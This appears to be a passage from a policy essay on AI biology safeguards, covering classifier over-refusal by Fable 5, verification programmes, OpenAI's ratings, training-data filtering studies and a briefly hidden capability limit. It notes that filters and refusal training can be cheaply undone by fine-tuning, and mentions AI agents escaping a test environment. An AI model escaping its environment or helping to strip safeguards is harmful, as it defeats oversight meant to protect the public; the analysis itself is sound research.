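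On 6 August, about eight weeks after launch, Anthropic switched to a retrained classifier. Anthropic had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail and had consulted experts inside and outside the company. Fable 5 could now usually help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and learn biology, and it could give doctors and nurses more support with clinical work.

The classifier still blocked requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* also lists drug design and doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology. By then, blocked biology requests went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so biologists who were still blocked got a better substitute than in June.

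#### The figures Anthropic published

The main figure was a drop of about 85% in biology fallbacks. In August, Anthropic applied this figure to "biology-related fallbacks" in general, but when it launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it applied the figure to fallbacks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

The two descriptions could imply very different drops in total biology fallbacks. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 fallbacks came from elementary questions and 400 from research, and only the elementary ones fell by 85%. That would leave 90 elementary fallbacks and 400 research ones, a total drop of only 51%. In that case a virologist might notice no improvement, even though a nurse would notice a big one. The descriptions agree if nearly all the fallbacks in Anthropic's tests came from elementary questions. They would also agree if fallbacks on research questions fell just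 as steeply, but that is hard to reconcile with the continuing block on most professional work.

Neither announcement gives a false-negative rate for the new classifier. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research. "Generally" could mean 99% of the time or 80%. Without a number, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from a better classifier and how much from a looser threshold. Anthropic could run the June and August classifiers on the same hazardous requests and publish the share that each one missed, without publishing the requests.

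Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier fires on material outside its intended scope. Professional virology is inside that scope, so if Fable turns away a vaccine researcher with a harmless request, the refusal doesn't count as a false positive. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists biology among the categories with the company's lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, again without a number. That rate leaves out harmless virology requests that the classifier blocks, however many there are.

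This definition can cost users a little money. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, and says that charging helps disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It doesn't charge for such blocks in cybersecurity, where false positives are more common. Fable costs $10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If Anthropic bills the blocked request at that rate, a biologist who attaches 50,000 tokens of files pays 50 cents for the refusal, and then pays separately for the weaker model's answer.

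### Biologists with and without vetted access

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations a model with safeguards designed for research and development. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers and companies would be able to join a programme of this kind "in the coming weeks". It announced the first participants about eleven weeks later, on 27 August, in *Expanding support for scientists*. Both models were offline for 18 days of that period under the government's order.

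The same announcement offered academic scientists a special plan and the chance to apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. Researchers in biology and chemistry could apply too, but only to use Opus models.

Anthropic developed the verification programme with the US government, and Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to American organisations. By mid-November, Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did not say in these announcements how many applicants it had accepted or rejected, so it is hard to know how much research the programme has allowed that the limits would otherwise have blocked.

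In September, Anthropic set tighter biology limits on Opus 5.5 than on its predecessor, Opus 5. Opus 5 had much the same biology safeguards as Opus 4.8, because Anthropic judged it less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects. Opus 5.5 has classifiers similar to Fable's. Anthropic says it now routes Opus 5.5 requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, because the newer model is more capable in biology.

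Results published later support that reason. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6% on a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. Since the company required vetting for Mythos 5.1, offering the same skill to everyone through Opus 5.5 would have been odd. But many modern medicines work by binding to a target, so the test measures a skill that is beneficial as well as dangerous.

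Automatic fallback is off by default for programmers who connect to Claude directly through its API. That may be why Opus 5.5 refused outright the metagenomics question that Opus 5 answered.

The table shows which model would usually answer each of three kinds of user, unless the weaker model's safeguards also blocked the request.

| User | At launch, 9 June | After 6 August | End of September |
|---|---|---|---|
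| Someone with an everyday health question | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5 |
| A professional with a virology question and an ordinary account | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| A professional in the verification programme | No programme yet | A Mythos model, for the first participants | Mythos 5.1 |

Anthropic clearly loosened its limits for the first and third groups. The virologist with an ordinary account also had a better model in September than in June, but newer models kept appearing that she couldn't use for her work. Her limits seem tighter if she compares her model with the one a vetted competitor is using, but not if she compares it with last year's.

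### Fear, haste or caution

People who think developers restrict too much could say that Anthropic acted out of fear and then gave in to complaints. Anthropic justified the original limits by the size of a possible catastrophe and gave no estimate of its probability, as one would expect from Sunstein's work on fear. The revision then helped people who ask everyday questions, who are numerous and easily annoyed, but left most professional research blocked. The public would find the losses from that blocked research hardest to see.

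The timing of Anthropic's changes fits less well with the account that alarming news drove the limits. The Next Web points out that Anthropic loosened them during a run of bad news, which included functioning viruses designed with AI and the escape of OpenAI's agents from their testing environment. On the day it launched Fable, before most users could complain, Anthropic had also promised to narrow the safeguards. And it left Opus 5 largely open while restricting Fable 5, although a company acting only out of alarm about viruses would have restricted both.

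Haste more easily explains why the launch limits were so broad. Anthropic said as much, and companies seldom volunteer that they released a product before part of it was ready. Waiting for the August classifier would have kept Fable from programmers for about eight weeks. Commercial pressure to avoid that delay led to more blocking rather than less, as the multitask model allows.

Commercial pressure also gave Anthropic a reason to loosen the limits once Fable was on sale. On its help pages, Anthropic invites users to report blocks that seem wrong and says it uses the reports to narrow the safeguards. It also stores Fable's traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives. Both practices will tend to make the classifier more permissive unless Anthropic's investigators find missed attacks at a similar rate. Anthropic says it also searches the stored data for attacks, but users who get Fable's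 help with a toxin are unlikely to report it.

If revenue were its only concern, though, Anthropic would probably have reopened professional biology sooner. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report, says that the company has built its own laboratory for physical experiments and bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, calls the field "by far" the biggest opportunity to benefit the world. These plans give Anthropic a strong reason to sell its best model to biologists, yet in mid-November it was still offering the model only to those it had vetted. But it may expect to earn most of the money from large drug companies, which can pass the vetting.

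Anthropic's own research weakens Bastiat's argument in this case, because the company can see some of what biologists are missing. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 helped its protein designers do parts of their work about ten times faster. It also reports that in later laboratory tests by two outside organisations, nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed bound to their targets, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field. But Anthropic's executives still can't see what an outside virologist would have done with the same help.

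A careful, unbiased developer might have acted in much the same way. Because it can relax a limit later but can't take back an answer, it has a reason to start strict while it is still learning. How strict depends on the cost of waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the broad block cost harmless users $5 million a week compared with having Fable's answers, or $40 million over eight weeks. A looser launch would have been worse only if it added more than a 1-in-250 chance of a $10 billion attack during those weeks. If Opus 4.8 was nearly as useful to them and the block cost only $4 million in total, the break-even chance would be 1 in 2,500. Anthropic's announcements give neither the cost nor the chance.

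This explanation best fits the change to Opus 5.5. Anthropic tightened the biology limits because the model had become more capable, and no public attack had forced it to. Customers probably didn't ask for the change. But it was also a precaution that did little harm, since biologists could still use Opus 5 and missed only the new model's improvement. Anthropic may also have acted out of fear, because it had published its five worrying biology cases the same month.

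This kind of caution makes sense only if the danger is real, and the evidence for that comes mostly from Anthropic. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, criticizes the company for disclosing no independent assessment of these risks for Mythos 5.1, though it had let third parties examine a near-final version for several other risks. The critique also says that Anthropic based its conclusion largely on subjective evidence.

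Haste therefore explains the breadth of the June limits better than fear does, and Anthropic's statements support this. Caution explains why virology stayed blocked even though unblocking it could have made money. The August revision does little to distinguish between the two explanations, because health questions draw the most complaints and are also the least dangerous part of biology. A company responding to complaints and a company following the best rule would both have unblocked them first.

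### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI's public record is harder to interpret because it consists largely of ratings. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and it must then have suitable safeguards before release.

In *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*, Nolan (2025) reported in June that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's High risk level in biology. He was more worried about people copying threats that experts already understood than about entirely new ones. The following month, OpenAI took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

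Anthropic had taken almost the same step with Opus 4 two months earlier. Both companies tightened their safeguards before they had proof of danger, which counts against a simple version of the view that developers ignore harms until they happen. Both still released their models, so neither had to accept the most expensive precaution, which was to withhold them.

Nolan quotes Heidecke as saying that even "one in 100,000 performance" wouldn't be accurate enough and that OpenAI needed "near perfection". If hazardous requests numbered 10,000 a year, a classifier that caught 99% of them would still miss 100. To miss only one, it would have to catch 99.99%. The quick way to reach that rate is to lower the classifier's threshold, which would also block many more harmless requests. Yet the Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's executives had told staff the models shouldn't say "no" too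 often. OpenAI would need a much better classifier to meet both demands.

The Journal's investigation, as The Decoder summarised it, also found that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's internal risk rating in autumn 2025. Without an explanation of what OpenAI lowered, this is poor evidence of a lasting relaxation of its biology limits. In its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, OpenAI kept the High rating in biology for GPT-5's successors, including GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. If the company had decided that GPT-5's abilities no longer justified the rating, it would probably have dropped the rating for at least one later model. The change may have concerned an internal assessment separate from the public rating, or only one version of GPT-5.

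An unchanged rating also doesn't mean unchanged limits. A High rating requires safeguards but doesn't set the threshold at which a filter blocks a request, so OpenAI could have raised or lowered that threshold many times without revising a system card. The best outside evidence of the threshold in 2026 comes from BioSecBench-Refusal, in which GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the tasks adapted from published research, so OpenAI was still blocking ordinary biology.

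Like Anthropic, OpenAI offers looser limits to institutions that pass its checks, so a scientist's access depends on where she works. The virologist in Taiwan who had no institutional account for OpenAI's programme could not have joined Anthropic's in September either, because Mythos 5.1 was then open only to organisations in the United States.

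## Restrictions that users cannot see

When Fable 5 blocked a biology question, the system told the user, who could then complain, switch to another model or apply for verification. Some restrictions give the user no such signal. If a developer uses data filtering or unlearning to keep virology out of a model, a virologist who asks it about viral replication still gets an answer, but the answer may be vague or wrong. She may decide that the model is bad at virology without suspecting that the developer restricted it.

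She could also lose more time than if the model had refused. In the earlier example, the scientist lost ten minutes getting the answer from another model. A scientist who trusts a plausible but wrong answer about growing cells might lose a week before she finds the mistake.

The developer learns less, too. A complaint about a refusal usually names the topic, whereas a thumbs-down on a weak answer looks like any other complaint about quality. If the virologist cancels her subscription, nothing links her departure to the developer's decision about training data a year earlier. Even a developer that made the link couldn't fix the problem by moving a threshold, and would have to train the model further or build a new one.

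Complaints should therefore restrain refusals much more than filtering or unlearning. The two developers in the worked example each observed half of the benefit, which gave them a benefit weight *b* of 0.1. If they observed only a twentieth of it when filtering data, *b* would fall to 0.01 and both would filter more. The stricter developer, whose harm weight *h* is 0.5, would go from five times too strict to fifty times. The looser developer has an *h* of 0.01, so its two weights would now be equal, and it could filter about the right amount of data while still refusing too few requests.

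All of this is inferred from who can observe what. Most of the evidence on actual filters comes from researchers who published what they removed.

### Filtering a language model's training data

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The models were small by current standards, each with 6.9 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

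To decide what to remove, the group used another model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to hazardous biology. The strong filter discarded any document that contained at least two of those terms, removing 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. A weaker version passed the documents flagged in the final stage to a classifier, and removed 4.96% of that stage's documents.

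The group preferred removing too much to missing hazardous documents, and it thinks its false-positive rate was probably high. Even the weaker version of its filter discarded a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients, a report on oil prices during the pandemic, and an article about a basketball tournament that ended early because of Covid. Discarding one harmless document matters less than a mistaken refusal, since a model can learn about basketball from many other pages. A filter does damage when it removes most of what people have written on a subject, which could happen to hepatitis B if virologists' ordinary vocabulary triggers the filter.

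The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the harder version of a test of knowledge related to biological weapons. The group then tried to restore the knowledge by *fine-tuning* the models, or training them further on chosen texts. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models whose safeguards the group had added after training.

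### The missing virology exam

O'Brien and colleagues report seeing no loss of unrelated abilities on three tests of reading and everyday reasoning and on MMLU, a general exam with 57 subjects. They used the 53 subjects outside biology as one test, and high-school and college biology as another. They left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlapped too much with the material they were trying to remove.

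That choice suited their question of whether removing hazardous biology would also damage a model's knowledge of law, history or basic science. But it means the tests of general ability don't measure what a working virologist would lose. A model could pass a college biology exam and still be useless for planning an experiment on viral entry into cells.

The test of hazardous knowledge is a better measure of her loss. One question asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which is basic knowledge for anyone developing a gene therapy. When a filtered model gets this question wrong, the study counts the error as averted harm, even though it is also part of the lost benefit.

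The models were also too weak to do much of a virologist's work even without a filter. The same filter might deprive her of far more help in a model as capable as Fable 5.

The virologist could recover some of the loss by supplying the missing material herself. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did well on questions about a biology paper when the prompt included its abstract. They suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could give trusted users access to a database of dual-use knowledge. Filtering would then not have to deprive every user of that knowledge, but the virologist would need to know that the model lacked it.

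O'Brien and colleagues found that several commercial developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results. Outsiders can count a model's refusals with a benchmark, but without an unfiltered copy for comparison, they can't tell which of its weak answers come from filtering.

### A genome model without human viruses

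Evo 2 is a *genome model*, which learns from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe it in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from every major kind of organism, but left out viruses that infect *eukaryotes*, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi. They did this because they planned to let anyone download the model and didn't want it to help people design viruses that cause human disease.

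The exclusion had a large effect. Brixi and colleagues found no correlation between Evo 2's scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses and laboratory measurements of how well the mutated proteins worked. When they tried to make the model generate proteins from dangerous human viruses, the output was effectively random.

Evo 2 doesn't refuse any input, so a researcher who enters a measles gene still gets a score for each mutation, in the same format as the scores for a human gene. Unless she has read about the exclusion, she may not realise that the measles scores are almost uninformative.

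The exclusion also covers viruses that infect only crops or fish, and viruses that scientists adapt to carry gene therapies into human cells. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that limiting what such models can do with viruses may hold back useful work such as vaccine design, where speed matters most during an epidemic.

The viruses that Brixi and colleagues kept, which infect bacteria, illustrate some of what including a group can lead to. Arc Institute, which led the project, reports in its retrospective *Evo 2* that scientists have since used AI to design working viruses of this kind. Such viruses might one day treat infections that have become resistant to antibiotics. Nobody can list similar results for the excluded viruses.

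### Putting the viruses back

Black and colleagues tried to restore the missing ability by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. They then tested it on 12 others by measuring its *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts the next letter of a sequence better. Guessing at random among the four letters of DNA gives a perplexity of 4. Evo 2's median on the 12 viruses was 3.83 before fine-tuning and 3.55 afterwards, so it was still not much better than guessing. A control version fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria scored 3.73, and chance could explain the difference between the two fine-tuned versions.

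The group also tested whether the fine-tuned Evo 2 could identify mutations that help the Covid virus escape antibodies. Given one mutation that does and one that doesn't, the model would pick the right one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 80% for EVEscape, a tool built for this purpose. On this task, the model would be little help to anyone who could already use EVEscape.

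Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if its training data had included these viruses, so the experiment can't show what share of the ability came back. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training protein models of the same size with and without viral proteins. In their largest models, filtering clearly worsened predictions about mutations in viral proteins but barely changed predictions about other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all the lost performance, using less than $80 of computing.

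Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing, but the text needed to do so may be much harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the hazardous-biology documents and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to produce, whereas most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

The virologist can also pay $80 to undo the filter, if she knows what the model is missing and has a colleague who can fine-tune it. Suppose that one in twenty legitimate users does this, and that half of malicious users do because they are more determined (these numbers are invented). The filter then removes 95% of the benefit but prevents only 50% of the harm, so it is worth having only if the total harm at stake is more than 1.9 times the total benefit. If nobody could undo the filter, the harm would only have to exceed the benefit.

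### Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research

In June 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders an unusual chance to see how users react to a hidden restriction, although this one concerned AI research instead of biology. In one paragraph of the 319-page system card published with Fable 5, the company disclosed that it would weaken the model's answer without telling the user when a request seemed to involve developing the most advanced AI models, for example by building the infrastructure to train them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. If AI developers sent one in every thousand requests, the limit could have weakened the answers to up to 30% of their requests.

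Critics protested within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. A day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, and users would see this every time, as with blocked biology requests.

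Anthropic agreed to tell users about the hidden limit in about a day but took eight weeks to revise the visible biology block. The difference is less surprising given that Anthropic kept the hidden limit and only had to disclose it, which is easier than building a better classifier. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop these refusals entirely.

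Users could protest only because Anthropic had disclosed the limit. They had had access to the model for only a few hours, and without the disclosure, a researcher who got a poor answer would have had little reason to suspect that Anthropic was responsible. The people affected were also unusually well placed to object, since AI researchers read system cards and some have large audiences online. Virologists who got weak answers from a filtered model would be less likely to find out why, or to get news coverage if they did.

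The episode therefore supports the claim that complaints can't restrain a limit nobody knows about. It also gives developers mixed incentives. A company that saw the reaction might decide never to hide a limit again, or it might decide not to disclose the limits it hides.

### Whether silent restrictions are broader

No published study appears to have compared how broadly developers apply silent and visible restrictions. In a statement reproduced by Willison, Anthropic explained the hidden limit by saying that visible safeguards have to be robust because users can probe them, while invisible ones "can be targeted more narrowly" with very few false positives.

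This reasoning is plausible. An attacker who gets a refusal learns roughly where the boundary is and can try a slightly different question, which is one reason for Anthropic's safety margin. An attacker who gets a weak answer learns much less, so a hidden limit can work with a smaller margin. But outsiders could not check that false positives were rare. Anthropic would also have found this harder to check, because users can't report mistakes they don't notice. And a visible limit can be very broad, as Fable 5's biology block was at launch.

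Unlike a hidden limit on individual requests, filtering requires the developer to decide what to remove long before anyone asks a question. The usual way of testing a filter can also make a broad one appear almost harmless. Maiwald and colleagues compared four filters. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. In models with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed about 42 times as many entries as the narrowest and did about 1.6 times as much damage to predictions about viral proteins. Predictions about non-viral proteins hardly changed.

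The group looked for the filter that most worsened the model's predictions about viral proteins while least affecting its other predictions. The broadest filter scored best, but only because the group counted worse predictions for any viral protein as a success, even if the protein came from a virus that infects only bacteria or potatoes. A developer that scored filters this way would choose the broadest one without seeing how it hindered plant scientists.

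The same experiments suggest that narrower filters are practical. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the model's performance fell mostly on those families. If Evo 2 behaves similarly, Brixi and colleagues could have kept many plant viruses without giving the model much ability with human viruses. But Evo 2 is a much larger model of a different kind, and Brixi and colleagues didn't have this result when they trained it.

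Evo 2 and *Deep Ignorance* thus both removed more data than the danger required, as the argument about complaints would predict. But their developers gave other reasons, namely caution about an open release and a preference for simple filters. They also documented their choices unusually well, so they may not be typical of developers who filter data and say little about it.

### Models that anyone can download

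Developers who publish a model's weights have a technical reason to filter its training data, whatever users think of it. Anyone who downloads the model can remove a separate safety classifier, and can usually undo refusal training with a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. Filtering is harder to undo, though someone with $80 and the right data can still do it.

These developers also have no logs once people run the model on their own computers, so they can't see when a virologist gets a useless answer or a poisoner gets a good one. They can't ban an account or recall downloaded copies, so a careful developer would filter more strictly before publishing the weights than before offering the same model through its own website.

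Few developers of biological models seem to take any such precaution. In 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a database of 1,196 AI models used in biology, nearly all released since September 2024, and found documented safeguards for 3.2% of them. The share was 95% among leading general-purpose language models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 1.4% among the rest. These percentages imply that about 17 of the specialised models had safeguards, and about six of those filtered their training data.

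Someone who thinks developers restrict too little could explain this by noting that a laboratory can count its model's citations and downloads, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from misuse. But there are at least four other explanations.

One is academic custom. Universities built most of the models, and scientists expect one another to share their work so that others can check and build on it. Developers shared the training data for 46% of the models and the code for running 58% of them.

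Many developers may also see little risk, and they may be right. Nearly half of the models design proteins or small molecules. A chemist whose model predicts how tightly a drug binds to its target may find nothing worth restricting.

Lack of money is another possible explanation. A university group usually can't afford staff to monitor users or vet applicants. But this explains missing monitoring better than missing filters, because removing viral proteins from a database that already labels them is cheap. Ordinary text has no such labels, but the classifier used to filter it in *Deep Ignorance* still needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

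Finally, some developers may think a filter is pointless if others can undo it so easily. If they are right that the filter would prevent almost no harm, leaving it out isn't under-restriction.

The gap between the two kinds of developer is also hard to explain by commercial pressure alone, since the companies with the most revenue at stake are the ones that have safeguards. Those companies also have more money, more public attention and more capable models, any of which could explain the gap.

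Epoch may have missed some safeguards, because it used AI to extract most of the information from papers and checked by hand only the entries that reported safeguards. Its count also gives equal weight to a model that predicts how easily a virus spreads and one that designs painkillers.

Epoch has removed the details of safeguards from the public database, but researchers with a legitimate interest can request them. These researchers could compare models that predict the properties of pathogens with models that design drugs. If developers leave out safeguards because they see little risk, the pathogen models should have safeguards much more often. If hardly any models in either group have them, developers' perception of low risk is a poor explanation, though custom, lack of money and doubts about filters could still explain the result.
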